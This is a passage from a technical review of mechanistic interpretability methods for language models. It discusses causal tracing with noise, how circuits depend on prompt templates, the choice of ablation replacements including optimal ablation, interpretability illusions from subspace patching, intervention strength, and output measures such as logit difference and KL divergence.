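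Zhang and Nanda tested whether this result depends on the noise. They selected 145 pairs of prompts from the same dataset, with subjects that could replace each other and had the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum". For comparison, they added noise scaled to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. In both cases, they ran GPT-2 XL on the corrupted input and restored a few adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token.

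When five layers were restored at a time, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was hardly visible with a similar subject. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were restored together, and the gap appeared in both probability and logit difference.

The two methods also detected different heads on the indirect object task. Zhang and Nanda either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added noise to its embedding, and averaged the results over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. The table shows how many of the main heads in each group they detected when they measured the probability of the right name.

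| Group | Replaced with the other name | Noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

With the logit difference, the two methods disagreed less and detected the same number of name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and negative name movers.

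### Does noise break the model's normal computation?

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise, besides removing information, can make a model's heads behave in ways they never would on real text, because the model never receives such noisy embeddings in training. They cite three observations on the indirect object task as evidence.

One example is head 0.10, a duplicate token head. It is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly. The noise removed most of its usual attention from the second "John" to the first, and patching gave this normally helpful head a negative effect.

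On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the other name replaced the second "John", they behaved the same way with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, they divided their attention almost evenly, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. This is weak evidence of damage by itself, since a model that works normally but lacks information about which name repeats might also divide its attention.

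The effect of restoring the S-inhibition heads is harder to explain by missing information alone. These heads steer the name movers' attention. When the corrupted prompt contained the other name, restoring the heads' clean activations recovered 104% of the gap in logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs. With noise, the same intervention recovered only 49%, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, which restoring these heads does not correct.

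They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory or exaggerated. Noise does not always produce a sharper peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacing tokens gave more concentrated effects. They recommend replacing the subject, and using noise only if no similar subject has the right number of tokens.

The lower peak for factual recall may also have a simpler cause. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals. An MLP layer that only detects that the subject is a landmark could have nearly the same activation for both, so patching it would have little effect. Noise also removes the information that the two landmarks share, so restoring the layer's original activation could make "Paris" more likely. The two methods would then give different results even if noise did no other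 damage. Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall do not separate these explanations.

Researchers who use noise must also choose how much to add. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied its amplitude from 0.01 to 5 while searching GPT-2 small for circuits, which are sets of connections between components that are supposed to account for a behaviour. As the noise increased, the circuits generally became less consistent and reproduced the model's answers less well. Above 0.5, they became more consistent again but still performed poorly, so agreement between repeated searches did not mean that the circuits were good.

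### Different wordings of one task

The effect of a component can also depend on parts of the prompt that stay the same in both runs. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, using a fast gradient-based estimate of each connection's effect. For subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses between singular and plural verbs, their prompts came from 15 sentence forms, each with a singular and a plural version. They kept enough connections for the circuits to reproduce the change in GPT-2 small's output to within 20% on average.

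To compare two circuits, Wu and colleagues divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. This measure, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between circuits from different groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

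They then tested whether a circuit found on one prompt works on another. One clean prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and its corrupted version began with "The senator likes". The other was "The teachers the parent", which could continue with "knows". Its corrupted version ended in "parents". The output measure was the probability of verbs with the right grammatical number minus the probability of verbs with the wrong one.

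| What produces the output | "The senators like…" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit from the same prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit from the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The "parent" circuit worked fairly well on the "senators" prompt, but the "senators" circuit failed on the "parent" prompt, where it made the wrong verb form more likely than the right one. The two circuits contained 712 and 754 connections and shared 164 of them (a Jaccard index of 0.126). Two sets of these sizes drawn at random from the roughly 32,500 connections in GPT-2 small would share about 17, so the overlap was far larger than chance would predict, but not large enough to make the circuits interchangeable.

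These two prompts differ in where the change occurs as well as in their wording. In the "senators" prompt, the change comes near the beginning, so attention heads have to carry information about number to the final position, where the model predicts the verb. In the "parent" prompt, only the last word changes, so activations at all earlier positions are the same in both runs, and the information that differs is already at the final position. Six of the 15 sentence forms change only the last word, while the other nine make an earlier change. Some apparent effects of wording may therefore come from the position of the change.

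### Why two studies of wording disagree

Méloux and colleagues report a mean Jaccard index of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, ranging from 0.64 for Llama-3.2-1B on the greater-than task to 0.89 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling the original prompts did. Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite Méloux and colleagues for the finding that paraphrased prompts can yield dramatically different circuits.

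Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues averaged each connection's score over a dataset before choosing the circuit. Averaging can hide differences between wordings. Suppose a dataset contains ten wordings in equal numbers. Each wording has its own connections, which score 1 on that wording and 0 on the others, and all ten share further connections that score 0.5 on every prompt. A wording's own connections rank first in a circuit for one prompt, but their average over the dataset is only 0.1, which puts them below the shared connections. Two datasets of this kind could give nearly identical circuits even though circuits for individual prompts barely overlap.

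The tasks also differed. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, which they considered too simple, so their mean does not cover the task on which Wu and colleagues found two nearly disjoint groups. The changes in wording may also have differed in size. A paraphrase can leave the order and grammatical role of the important words almost unchanged, whereas Wu and colleagues' sentence forms put the noun that controls the verb in quite different constructions.

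Random variation between prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Wu and colleagues' circuits overlapped substantially within each group even though each came from a single prompt. The results are compatible if a model uses some connections for many wordings and others for only a few. The size of the shared part would then depend on how much the wordings vary.

Wu and colleagues go further, arguing that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task because the task can be expressed in an unlimited number of templates. They note that Gabriel Franco and colleagues observed the same dependence on templates with a different search method in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), and proposed looking for circuits for templates instead of tasks. Agreement between two methods makes it less likely that the dependence is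 an artefact of either one.

The overlap is not near zero for every task. Wu and colleagues also studied how small models of computer code close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Circuits for different templates had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a comparable model with very few nonzero weights. Each circuit contained about 5% of all connections, so the index for random circuits would be about 0.03. Some of the overlap may come from connections that serve many purposes. As Wu and colleagues further reduced the number of nonzero weights, the overlap between circuits for different tasks became about as large as the overlap between circuits for different templates of the quotation-mark task.

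They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts on which a model uses the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition. But this would also change what researchers are studying, because they usually want to know how a model handles a task they have chosen, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Under this definition, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small could be two or more tasks.

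### From prompt pairs to the effect for a task

Méloux and colleagues define the quantity that an average over prompts is supposed to estimate. In the notation used here, and with the sign chosen so that a helpful component has a positive effect, it is

average effect = E[Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))], with (a, a') drawn from D

where D is the joint distribution of clean and corrupted prompts. The average therefore belongs to a component and a distribution together. Changing the rule that produces corrupted prompts changes D, even if every clean prompt stays the same.

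To call this average the effect for a task, a researcher needs prompts that cover the wordings the claim is about, including ones that put the important words in different positions and constructions. The average for each wording also matters. If a head has an effect of 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest because their wordings differ, its overall average is 1, which describes neither half. If the wording with the effect of 2 makes up 90% of the prompts instead, the average rises to 1.8 even though the model is the same.

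The set of prompt pairs also needs a contrast for each step the claim covers. For letter counting, this means changing the letter in some pairs and the word in others. A single average over both would give a low score to a component that handles only the letter or only the word, so it is better to report the two effects separately.

Using each pair in both directions prevents the result from depending on which prompt the researcher calls clean, but it can hide interactions. Reversing both a pair and its output measure swaps the two indirect effects. In the earlier worked example, the effects of 2 and 1 would therefore both average 1.5, and the average interaction would be zero. Along with the similarity of the prompts, this may help explain why Vaidvanathan and colleagues found close agreement between noising and denoising for swapped names. Measuring the interaction separately in each direction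 avoids the problem.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with prompts that the model gets wrong. GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts correctly. Datta and colleagues studied models whose accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among three counts, so they patched only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt and had a clearly weaker preference for it on the corrupted one. This makes the effects measurable, but the average effect then describes how the models behave when they favour the right answer, which may be very different from how they usually process such prompts. For example, some of the Qwen models almost always answered "1", so a preference for the right answer may often have been a preference for "1".

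The result also depends on how scores are averaged. Datta and colleagues averaged a component's scores across token positions, weighting each score by its absolute value so that many small effects would not dilute a few strong ones. For scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the weighted average is 1, while the ordinary average is 0.25. The weighted average helps to find components that matter at some positions, but it does not estimate the average effect in the formula.

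Even a varied set of prompts covers only some of the ways to express a task. A direct test is to hold out several templates, choose the important components using the rest, and measure those components' effects on the held-out templates. If the effects shrink or change sign there, the average effect applies only to the wordings used to measure it.

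## The choice of replacement activations

After choosing the prompts, a researcher must also choose a replacement for a component's activation. For ablation, several replacement values carry no information about the particular input, and the measured effect of the same component can differ greatly between them.

### The options

In the table, m is the replacement activation in a run on prompt a, D is a dataset of prompts, and E is an average over D.

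| Replacement | Value of m |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean over a dataset | E[M(x)], pooled over all positions |
| Mean per position | E[Mₜ(x)], calculated separately for each position t |
| Random prompt ("resample ablation") | M(x), with x drawn at random from D |
| Matched prompt | M(a') |
| Added noise | M(a) + ε, with ε drawn at random |
| Optimal constant | The m that minimises E[L(x, m)] |

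The loss L(x, m) measures how far the model's output on prompt x moves from its ordinary output when the component has activation m. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the optimal constant and called a replacement "total" if it is statistically independent of the prompt. Zero, a mean, a random prompt's activation and the optimal constant are all total replacements.

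The other two replacements remove only part of the original information. A matched prompt shares most of its words with the clean one, so its activation still carries information about those words. Adding noise to an activation leaves the original activation in the sum. Causal tracing adds noise to the input embeddings rather than to the activation being studied. A mean per position removes what is specific to the prompt, but it keeps whatever all the prompts have in common at that position, such as the fixed words of a template.

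### A component with a constant output

Suppose an MLP layer adds 5.1 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and 4.9 on the other half. An attention head adds 1 on the first half and subtracts 1 on the second, and the rest of the model always subtracts 4. On a clean prompt from the first half, the logit difference is 5.1 + 1 − 4 = 2.1. The matched prompt comes from the second half. The table shows how far each replacement lowers the logit difference on the clean prompt.

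| Replacement | Effect of the MLP layer | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 1 |
| Random prompt (average) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Matched prompt | 0.2 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes the MLP layer look vital, with five times the head's effect, while mean ablation makes it look irrelevant, with a tenth of the head's effect. Both results are correct. Without the layer's constant output, the model would give the wrong answer, but the layer carries almost no information about which prompt the model is processing.

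*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary replacement value, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation cannot detect a contribution that is the same on every prompt in the dataset.

The gap can be just as large in a real model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B completes artificial strings of nested brackets. The logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one averaged 3.56. Setting the outputs of all eight first-layer heads to zero lowered it by 1.78, while replacing them with their means at each position lowered it by only 0.14. For brackets in natural text, the difference started at 13.16 and the two drops were much closer, at 2.28 and 1.69. So most of what these heads contribute on the artificial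 strings depends on position alone, while their contribution on natural text depends more on the particular input.

The choice of replacement also changes how components rank. Gong and colleagues tested how well the effect of ablating each head alone identifies the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.603 when they replaced activations with zero, 0.691 with a random prompt's activation and 0.753 with a mean. Their method, which ablates the primary heads first, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all three replacements.

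### Lost information and false information

An ablation can harm a model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later components would have used. Spoofing is the damage done by the replacement activation itself. The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as a different one. It may also conflict with the information carried by other components, which puts later layers into states that never occurred in training.

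A small example separates the two. Suppose that a component's activation M is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", each on half of the prompts, and that the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is 3M. The intact model gives the right answer a probability of 95%. Measure the loss as the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over prompts:

| Activation | Probability of the right answer | Average loss |
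|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.05 |
| Mean (0) | 50% | 0.69 |
| Random prompt | 95% on half of the draws, 5% on the other half | 1.55 |

Both replacements remove all the information the component carried about the input. The random prompt's activation adds a further 0.86 to the measured effect because, half of the time, it gives the model false information with high confidence. A researcher who takes the full 1.55 as the value of the lost information overestimates that value by more than a factor of two.

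### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be the gap between the intact model's performance and the best performance the model could reach without information from that component. Replacing the component with the optimal constant measures exactly this gap. Any total ablation draws its replacement from a distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual values and can't be lower than the loss from the best value. The optimal constant carries no more information about the input than other total replacements, so any loss above the optimum must come from spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain even with the optimal constant, because every possible value might carry some information.

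No formula gives the replacement constant, so the paper starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. It then compares six replacements for every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. A "matched" prompt here is one with new, distinct names.

| Replacement | Median share of the effect that remains under optimal ablation | Rank correlation with the matched-prompt effects |
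|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over matched prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this account, spoofing makes up about nine tenths of a typical component's effect under zero ablation and about two thirds under mean ablation. The correlations are weaker evidence for optimal ablation, because they show that it ranks components much as matched prompts do, which supports it only for a reader who already trusts matched prompts. In practice, optimal ablation has the advantage of not needing matched prompts, which are hard to write for many behaviours.

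Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. They trained the constant on 60% of the facts and tested it on the rest. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, the highest recovery for any five layers was 20.2%. For groups of five layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The peak is high partly because they trained the constant to maximize recovery. The low values in the middle layers are more informative, since the same training favoured high recovery there too.

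In a third experiment, they replaced the output of every later attention layer at the last token with trained constants. When they did this from about layer 35 of GPT-2 XL, the change in predictions, measured as a loss, was less than 0.01, so the last position already held nearly all the information needed for the prediction by that layer. They also used the method to score circuits, where the choice of replacement matters even more.

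The optimal constant depends on the dataset as well as the component. If every prompt in the dataset should be completed with a name, and a head signals this, then a constant can supply the same signal and the head will appear to do nothing. Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, can therefore miss a component that contributes the same thing on every prompt. A small effect means that the component matters little for distinguishing between the prompts in this dataset.

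### Why a mean has no indirect effects

The pure and total indirect effects both take the replacement activation from a second prompt. A mean is usually not the component's activation on any prompt. In the "yes" and "no" example, the mean is 0, but the activation is always 1 or −1. No prompt can take the place of a', so there is no total effect to divide, denoising run to compare with, or interaction to calculate. The same is true when the replacement is zero or the optimal constant.

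Mean ablation can produce an effect even when patching between real prompts produces none. Suppose that the output is Y = M², where the activation M is 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest. The output is 1 on every prompt, and patching in the activation from any other prompt leaves it at 1, so both indirect effects are zero for every pair of prompts. Mean ablation sets M to 0, which lowers the output to 0 and gives an effect of 1.

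A random prompt's activation does fit the definitions. The average effect of resample ablation is

E[Y(a) − Y(a, M(x))], with x drawn from D

which is the total indirect effect averaged over corrupted prompts chosen at random. In a linear model it equals the effect of mean ablation, as in the first example above. The "causal indirect effect" in *Causality ≠ Invariance* uses an average activation, so it is strictly only an analogue of the pure indirect effect.

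A researcher who has two prompts and a fixed replacement m can still split the total effect in another way:

Y(a) − Y(a') = [Y(a, m) − Y(a', m)] + {[Y(a) − Y(a, m)] − [Y(a') − Y(a', m)]}

The first bracket is the controlled direct effect, and the rest is the effect of the ablation on the clean prompt minus its effect on the corrupted one. In the earlier worked example, where setting the head to zero gave 2.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the equation becomes 4 = 2.5 + (0.5 + 1).

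### Activations outside the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often interventions produce activations that no natural input would in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They proved that copying individual coordinates from one natural activation to another will eventually produce such activations unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They also measured the effect of three common intervention methods in language models. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each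 other.

They consider such a shift harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it, as when the next weight matrix maps its direction to zero. They consider it harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

Their example is a small circuit with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The circuit assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each activation from class B, which should move it into class A.

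| Activation entering the circuit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

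The intervention succeeds both times, but the first success comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues point out that moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that the effect was unnatural. But that mixture is the average of the two class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and all three units output zero for it, so the circuit would not assign the average of class A to class A. The check is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the example also shows how badly a mean can represent the activations it averages.

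A harmful shift can also go undetected in the experiment. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a signal from the context and show that the same intervention produces class A when the signal is weak, but an unrelated class C for some stronger signals that would not produce C without the intervention. They call this a dormant behavioural change and note that ruling it out would require testing every context.

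If a shift activates a hidden pathway, that is a serious objection to the claim that the model normally uses a direction, but no objection to the weaker claim that changing the direction controls the output.

### The dispute over patching a subspace

The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction to patch. To patch along a direction v (a vector of length 1), they replace only the part of the activation that lies along v:

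patched activation = M(a') + (v · M(a) − v · M(a')) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction v such that replacing an activation's component along v with its value from another prompt changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find a direction that the model does not use. Such a direction combines a disconnected direction, along which the activations differ between the prompts without affecting later computation, with a dormant direction, which would change the output but has the same value on both prompts.

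Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. With an input of 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Patching the third unit from a run with an input of 3 gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3, as expected. But patching along the sum of the first two units' directions gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is again 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, because the difference between the two runs in the disconnected unit changes the value of the dormant one.

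Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They swapped the order of the two names in the first clause of the indirect object prompts and used DAS to look for a direction that the model uses to distinguish the two orders. They searched the neurons of MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and separately searched the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a 100% reduction means that the logit difference falls to zero.

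| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in these neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect vanished when the part of the direction that doesn't change the layer's output was removed. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has at least 2,304 such disconnected dimensions, because it compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

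Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network lends some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the genuine one and turns the old signal into a disconnected and dormant pair. They answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

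### A test with planted pathways

Neither side could say how often hidden pathways make results misleading, because nobody knows which pathways a real model has. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The added units stay inactive on every test prompt but become active when an intervention pushes later layers out of their usual state. Repeating an intervention with these units switched off shows whether its success depended on them.

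DAS readily found the planted pathways. For the three types of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on the planted pathways in every model. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. So a direction that reliably changes the answer is poor evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier pathway exists.

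Measuring the distance between the altered activation and natural ones did not identify these cases. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen had better results with a test further downstream, in which they limited each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored from 0.82 to 1.00 on the same three types. On a fourth type, which keeps each neuron within its range and makes only their combination unnatural, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

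In the unmodified models, no successful patch of a full activation depended on neurons outside their normal range, and at most 0.8% of successes with standard DAS did. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, some successes did depend on such neurons, including 49 of 154 on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures favour the view that illusions are rare in practice, but the test detects at most 2.6% of pathways of the fourth type. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions than among the neurons of an MLP layer.

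### Intervention strength

A replacement need not be all or nothing. A researcher can move an activation part of the way towards its replacement r:

m = (1 − ε) M(a) + ε r

Here ε is the strength of the intervention, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full replacement). Weak interventions keep the activation close to its natural value. If they ranked components in the same order as full ablation, researchers would have less reason to worry about unnatural activations.

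Ji and colleagues applied this to all 144 heads and MLP layers of Pythia-1B, with strengths of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% towards either zero or the mean per position. They recorded six output measures but analysed strength with one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution over next tokens moves from the original. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so for weak interventions it grows with the square of the strength:

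effect ≈ k ε²

When an intervention is weak, a component's effect is roughly k times the square of the intervention's strength, where the constant k differs between components. The measurements fitted this almost perfectly at strengths between 1% and 3%, where the median exponent was 2.000 to 2.001. Tripling a weak intervention therefore multiplies a typical component's effect by nine, and the ranking of components by k barely changes.

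The square law need not hold all the way to full strength. Suppose one component's effect starts as 4ε² but levels off at 1, while another's is 2ε² throughout. At a strength of 10%, the first component has twice the effect of the second (0.04 against 0.02), but at full strength it has half the effect (1 against 2).

Ji and colleagues compared the ranking at each intervention strength with a fixed score for how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in a component's weights, but did not compare the rankings with one another. On the artificial bracket strings, the rank correlation stayed at about 0.64 from the weakest intervention to the strongest. For brackets in natural text, it was low throughout and moved only from 0.19 to 0.16. This is compatible with stable rankings but does not establish them, because two rankings that each correlate at 0.64 with a third can correlate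 with each other as low as 2 × 0.64² − 1 = −0.18. The data would allow a direct comparison of the rankings, both for this output measure and for the other five.

Some experiments apply interventions at more than full strength. Grant and colleagues mention work that multiplied activations by up to 15. In the models with planted pathways, Liu and Chen applied DAS directions trained before the planting at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. On the pronoun task in the two Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the successes relied mainly on pathways that push neurons out of range, although the training that produced these directions could not have selected for those pathways.

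## The choice of output measure

A patched run gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the output measure Y reduces these tens of thousands of numbers to one. Two researchers can report different effects for the same component from identical runs if they use different measures.

### Seven measures

In the table, r is the right answer, w is a chosen wrong answer, ℓ is a token's logit and P is its probability. Pₐ is the next-token distribution in the ordinary run on the clean prompt.

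| Measure | Formula | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(r) | Effects when P(r) is close to 0 or 1 |
| Log probability | ln P(r) | Further gains once r is very likely |
| Logit difference | ℓ(r) − ℓ(w) | Changes in any third answer |
| Probability ratio | P(r) / P(w) | Changes in any third answer, and effects where the ratio is small |
| KL divergence | Σᵥ Pₐ(v) ln[Pₐ(v) / P(v)] | The direction of the change |
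| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which r has the highest logit | Changes that leave the top answer the same |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Share of patched runs that give the answer a proposed causal model predicts | Changes that leave the top answer the same |

The probability ratio is the exponential of the logit difference. Some researchers use the right answer's logit alone, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a single logit has an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. They add that Y can also be a quantity inside the model. For example, a researcher who wants to know what controls a name mover head can use its attention weight on "Mary" as Y.

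Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network gives the answer predicted by a hypothesis about what a component stores. Suppose a researcher proposes that some heads in GPT-2 small store which name repeats, and that the model then answers with the other name. If "John" repeats in one prompt and "Mary" in another, patching these heads from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". The accuracy needs to be compared with that of the unpatched model, because the network may give the predicted answer even without the patch. If it does so for half of the prompt pairs, a patch that does nothing scores 50%.

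### The same gain on different scales

Suppose that a model can give only two answers. The right answer's probability then depends only on the logit difference:

P(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit difference))

The table shows what happens when a component adds 2 to the logit difference from three different starting points.

| | From −4 to −2 | From −1 to 1 | From 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.8% to 11.9% | 26.9% to 73.1% | 95.3% to 99.3% |
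| Gain in probability | 10.1 points | 46.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Gain in log probability | 1.89 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Gain in probability ratio | 0.12 | 2.35 | 128 |
| Gain in accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The component looks most important in the first column when measured by log probability, in the middle column when measured by probability, and in the last column when measured by the probability ratio. Dividing the change in the ratio by the starting ratio, as Vig and colleagues did, gives the same effect in every column. The ratio always grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so the proportional effect is about 6.4.

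Heimersheim and Nanda consider logits the more natural unit for a transformer because the components' contributions to them add up, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 gets a score of 1, whatever the other components contribute.

A curved scale can also create an interaction where the logits have none. Suppose the logit difference is −4 on the corrupted prompt, the component's clean activation adds 2 and the bypass adds 4, each regardless of the other. Both indirect effects are then 2, and the interaction is zero. In probabilities, the four runs give:

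- Y(a') = 1.8%
- Y(a', M(a)) = 11.9%
- Y(a, M(a')) = 50.0%
- Y(a) = 88.1%

Measured in probabilities, the pure indirect effect is 10.1 percentage points, the total indirect effect is 38.1, and the interaction is 28.0. A researcher who used only probabilities might conclude that the component's effect depends on the rest of the circuit, although the component adds the same amount to the log-odds with or without the rest of the circuit.

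### Harmful components near zero probability

Denoising a harmful component lowers the correct answer's probability, which cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", GPT-2 small gave the originally correct name an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could have an average effect below −0.03. They counted a head as harmful if its effect was more than two standard deviations below the mean, which in this case meant below −0.027. Negative name mover 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability, but they detected it when they measured logit difference.

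With noise instead of a new name, the probability of the right name was 0.13, so it had more room to fall, and both negative name movers passed the threshold. With three unrelated names, the probability was only 0.0005. Neither head could then be detected using probability, but both could still be detected using the logit difference.

Noising starts from the clean prompt, where the probability of the right answer may already be near its upper limit. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 0.48 on clean prompts, which leaves room for change in both directions. But if a model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, removing a harmful component can raise it by at most 0.01.

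### KL divergence and the direction of change

Suppose a model with two possible answers has a logit difference of 1 on the clean prompt. Noising a helpful component lowers this to −1, and noising a harmful one raises it to 3. The KL divergence from the clean output is 0.46 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Both numbers are positive, so a ranking by KL divergence mixes helpful and harmful components.

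In denoising, Zhang and Nanda instead measured how much the patch reduces the divergence from the clean output:

effect = KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched)

One option is to measure how much closer a patch moves the model's output to the clean distribution. The score is negative if the patch moves the output further away. A patch that makes the model more confident in the right answer than it was on the clean prompt can score lower than a weaker patch that reproduces the clean output.

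Heimersheim and Nanda consider KL divergence a good choice for comparing the full outputs of two runs. It penalises deviations in either direction, which helps when a researcher wants to reproduce a model's behaviour, including its mistakes. But it also responds to changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

### Third answers and damaged outputs

Suppose the logits are 2 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 5 for "the", and no other token matters. The logit difference between the names is 2, and the probability of "Mary" is 4.7%. A head that promotes names in general then adds 4 to the logits of both names. The probability of "Mary" rises to 66.5% and "Mary" becomes the top answer, but the logit difference is still 2.

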